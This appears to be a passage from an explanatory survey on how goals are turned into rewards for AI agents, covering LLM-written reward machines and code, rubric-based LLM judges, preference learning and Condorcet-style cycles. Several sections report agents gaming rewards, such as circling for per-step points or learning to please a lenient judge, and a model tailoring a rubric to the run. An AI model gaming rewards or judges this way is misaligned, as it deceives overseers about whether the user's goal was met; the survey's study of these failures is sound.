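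To test the translation, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 English descriptions of four grid tasks, five times each. o3 produced a correct reward machine all 20 times. GPT-4o succeeded 15 times and always failed on the six-object task, for which the hand-written machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each failure was due to one wrong transition.

These descriptions were far more complete than everyday requests. They specified the size of the reward, when the run ends and what happens after a violation, so the models did not have to guess what anyone meant. Even careful descriptions can contain errors. The paper gives the order of colours in one task as red, blue, green in one place and as red, green, blue in the prompt for the language models.

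Translating goals from ordinary language makes it easy to request order, repetition and prohibitions, provided the vocabulary includes the relevant facts. But the agent is misjudged when the detector is wrong, and the chance of at least one error grows over a run. For example, if the goal is to avoid triangles and the detector has a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting one at each step, an agent that avoids every triangle for 100 steps still has a 63 percent chance of being penalized.

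### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write the achievement function as ordinary code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python functions that reward an agent after each step. The functions can store information during a run, so they can give a bonus only the first time the agent picks up a key. In principle, such code can express any goal that a program can compute from the record of a run, including goals that require counting without a limit.

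After a short trial run, automatic checks looked for signs of trouble, such as high rewards with few successes, and the model revised its code up to three times. The agents' success rates, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Task | Built-in reward only | First draft | Revised code | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal (8 × 8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
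| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, the model's code was worse than no extra reward. One early draft for the key-and-door task gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. Other drafts contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

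Revision worked partly because the model received a list of common mistakes along with the results. When it received only the numerical results, success on the corridor task fell to 11.5 percent. When models had the same list and full documentation for their first drafts, revision brought no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

All four tasks came with a test for success, so the checks could detect when an agent was walking in circles. The code mainly made an existing goal easier to learn. Such code is harder to get right when the goal is open-ended. *medR* (2026) tested several models on writing rewards for medical treatment from open-ended clinical prompts, and the results were consistently poor. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to writing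 one function for a whole task, and splits the task into short stages instead.

### Grading a whole run against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language. A language model acting as the judge reads the record of a run and decides which criteria the agent has met. Nobody has to define symbols or write code, and a criterion can concern anything in the run, including style.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents such a judge for agents that use websites. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to either of two magazines and buy it on Amazon. The judge writes a rubric from the task, finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion, and gives separate grades for how well the agent worked and whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks an otherwise faultless agent,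 the agent gets full marks for its work but fails on the outcome. A separate check looks for unwanted side effects, such as buying a warranty with the product.

The judge passed only 1 and 8 percent of the failed runs in two sets that people had labelled, one of 140 runs and the other of 106. An earlier judge without a rubric, WebVoyager, passed 45 and 60 percent. But the new judge rejected almost a third of the successful runs in both sets, so an agent trained with it would often get no reward for doing what the user wanted.

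The judge's evidence matters as well as its criteria. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared judges on 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks, such as whether a spreadsheet's figures were correct. Two bankers had marked each criterion and agreed 92 percent of the time. A second set covered personal errands, such as scheduling and sending messages. The error rates for three of the judges were:

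| What the judge can examine | Banking | Errands |
|---|---|---|
| Only the record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| The files and tools themselves | 9.2% | 5.3% |

The judge that read only the actions was wrong most often about how the finished documents looked, with an error rate of 17 percent. No single action shows how a slide turned out. The judge that read extracted text did badly on errands, where it often mattered whether a tool had sent a message or booked an event. The judges differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. But the results are consistent with a limitation that Markov rewards share, that no criterion can depend on something the record leaves out.

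Even a perfect record of one run can't settle a goal about risk, such as the gambler's.

### When the agent learns to please the judge

A judge's errors matter more in training than in testing, because the agent learns whatever behaviour scores well. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a rubric, written by a language model, that checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer with the right capital and a factual error elsewhere got full marks.

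A confident tone can also mislead judges. In a small study with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge with a generic rubric passed 17 percent of failed runs. A rubric developed from labelled examples reduced this to 12 percent, but the difference was only three runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this kind of problem during training by using a stronger model to regrade the agent's answers. If the two scores diverge, the agent is probably learning what the first judge rewards instead of doing better work.

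Hand-written checks can be too strict, so they aren't a safe alternative to learned judges. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judges with expert labels on over 1,300 runs of web agents and found that rule-based checks rejected many valid runs.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often tell which of two runs is better without being able to list any criteria. Researchers can learn a reward from such choices by giving each run a score r and assuming that:

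chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should prefer A half the time if A and B have equal scores, and two times in three if A's score is higher by log 2, about 0.69. Training adjusts the scores to match people's choices as closely as possible, and the agent then maximises the score.

Learning a score from people's comparisons spares them from writing down the goal, but someone still has to choose the score's format. A score that sums Markov rewards for each step of a run can't reproduce the choices of the diner who wants variety, however many comparisons it is trained on, but a network that scores the whole day can.

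Some evidence suggests that people's judgements of a run depend on its history. The inventors of the bedroom games cared how the ball got into the bin, since carrying it there didn't count as a throw. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people watch 931 runs of agents using phone apps and label each as a success or failure. Language models given only the last screenshot matched these labels 2.4 to 7 percentage points less often than models given up to 48. This evidence is indirect, because the last screen may not show what the agent has done to the phone. A more direct test would show people pairs of runs with the same ending and different histories.

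### A circle that no score fits

Sometimes no score can reproduce people's choices, even one that takes the whole run into account. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three chatbot responses. People prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. To match these choices, the scores would have to satisfy:

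r_A − r_B = log 2

r_B − r_C = log 2

r_C − r_A = log 2

The left sides add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but the right sides add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best compromise gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a chance of one half for every pair and loses all the information in the choices.

This can happen even when everyone is consistent. Suppose a parent, a teacher and a pupil compare three possible school years. One brings top marks, another the greatest improvement, and the third a lasting interest in science.

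| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | marks | improvement | interest |
| Teacher | improvement | interest | marks |
| Pupil | interest | marks | improvement |

Two of the three prefer marks to improvement, two prefer improvement to interest, and two prefer interest to marks. A score can represent each person's ranking, but not the pooled choices, which form a cycle. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the 18th century.

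Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model can hide such a circle by ignoring the features that distinguish the responses. If the model uses only features that A and C share, they must get the same score, which hides the circle but also loses a real preference for C. A more detailed model loses less of this information but leaves more disagreement that no score can fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often fitted best. The limits of what scores can express can't fully explain this result, since a detailed model could always ignore the extra features.

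### What "do well in school" leaves open

Each route would turn "do well in school" into something more definite, and the resulting judge could work flawlessly and still reward the wrong thing. A translator into reward machines has no symbol for "well" and would have to substitute one, such as "the pupil has passed the exam". A model writing code might reward the average mark. A model writing a rubric might add criteria nobody mentioned. Rosset and colleagues list these "phantom criteria" among the common faults of such rubrics.

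This isn't the same problem as being unable to express "jump twice" with a condition on the final state. There the goal is clear and the format is too weak. Drago and colleagues make a similar distinction about people who can't choose between two runs. Drago and colleagues note that the request may be ambiguous or the information incomplete, but the person may also see a real conflict between objectives. Most methods discard these answers without asking which it was. For goals, there are three situations to tell apart:

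| Situation | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump twice", as a condition on the final state | memory in the format | a richer format |
| A pupil wants to "do well in school" | a definite meaning | asking the pupil |
| Parent, teacher and pupil have explained what they mean and disagree | a shared ranking | deciding how much each view counts |

A richer format does not help the pupil, because the format can be chosen only once the pupil's meaning is clear. If the pupil explains that only the final mark in each subject matters, a test on the last state is enough. If the pupil wants steady effort all year, the goal needs memory of earlier states.

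Even simple tasks can be vague. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through a different website from the one the user named. They assume that most users would accept this, but some wouldn't. Using their own guidelines, they also rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures.

### Leaving the goal open

One response is to settle every detail before the agent starts, which is hard because people often don't know which details will matter. The rubrics by Rosset and colleagues partly solve this with conditional criteria. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the rubric has a criterion for each kind, and only one applies once the run shows what was in stock. Unwanted side effects can't be listed in advance, so the judge looks for them afterwards.

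A person can leave more than that open and answer questions later. Suppose a tutor is unsure which of three things a pupil means, and the most likely, top marks, has a probability of 50 percent. If acting on the right meaning is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one is worth 0, acting on the most likely meaning has an expected value of 0.5. If asking a question settles the matter but reduces the value by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9. Until the pupil answers, the tutor can start with work that serves all three meanings, such as the homework due tomorrow.

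Later clarification also lets people correct judgements they made with too little information. Rosset and colleagues asked people to grade runs, then showed them the judge's reasoning. People changed about 17 percent of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge pointed out a problem they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to the judge.

The goal can shift to fit whatever the agent did. When Rosset and colleagues asked a language model to write the rubric and grade the run in a single request, it tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour. They now have the model write the rubric without seeing the run. A tutor whose pupil has excellent marks but no curiosity has a similar incentive to suggest that marks were always the point. The pupil can guard against this by deciding early which questions to leave open, and by answering them before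 seeing which answer would make the tutor look successful.
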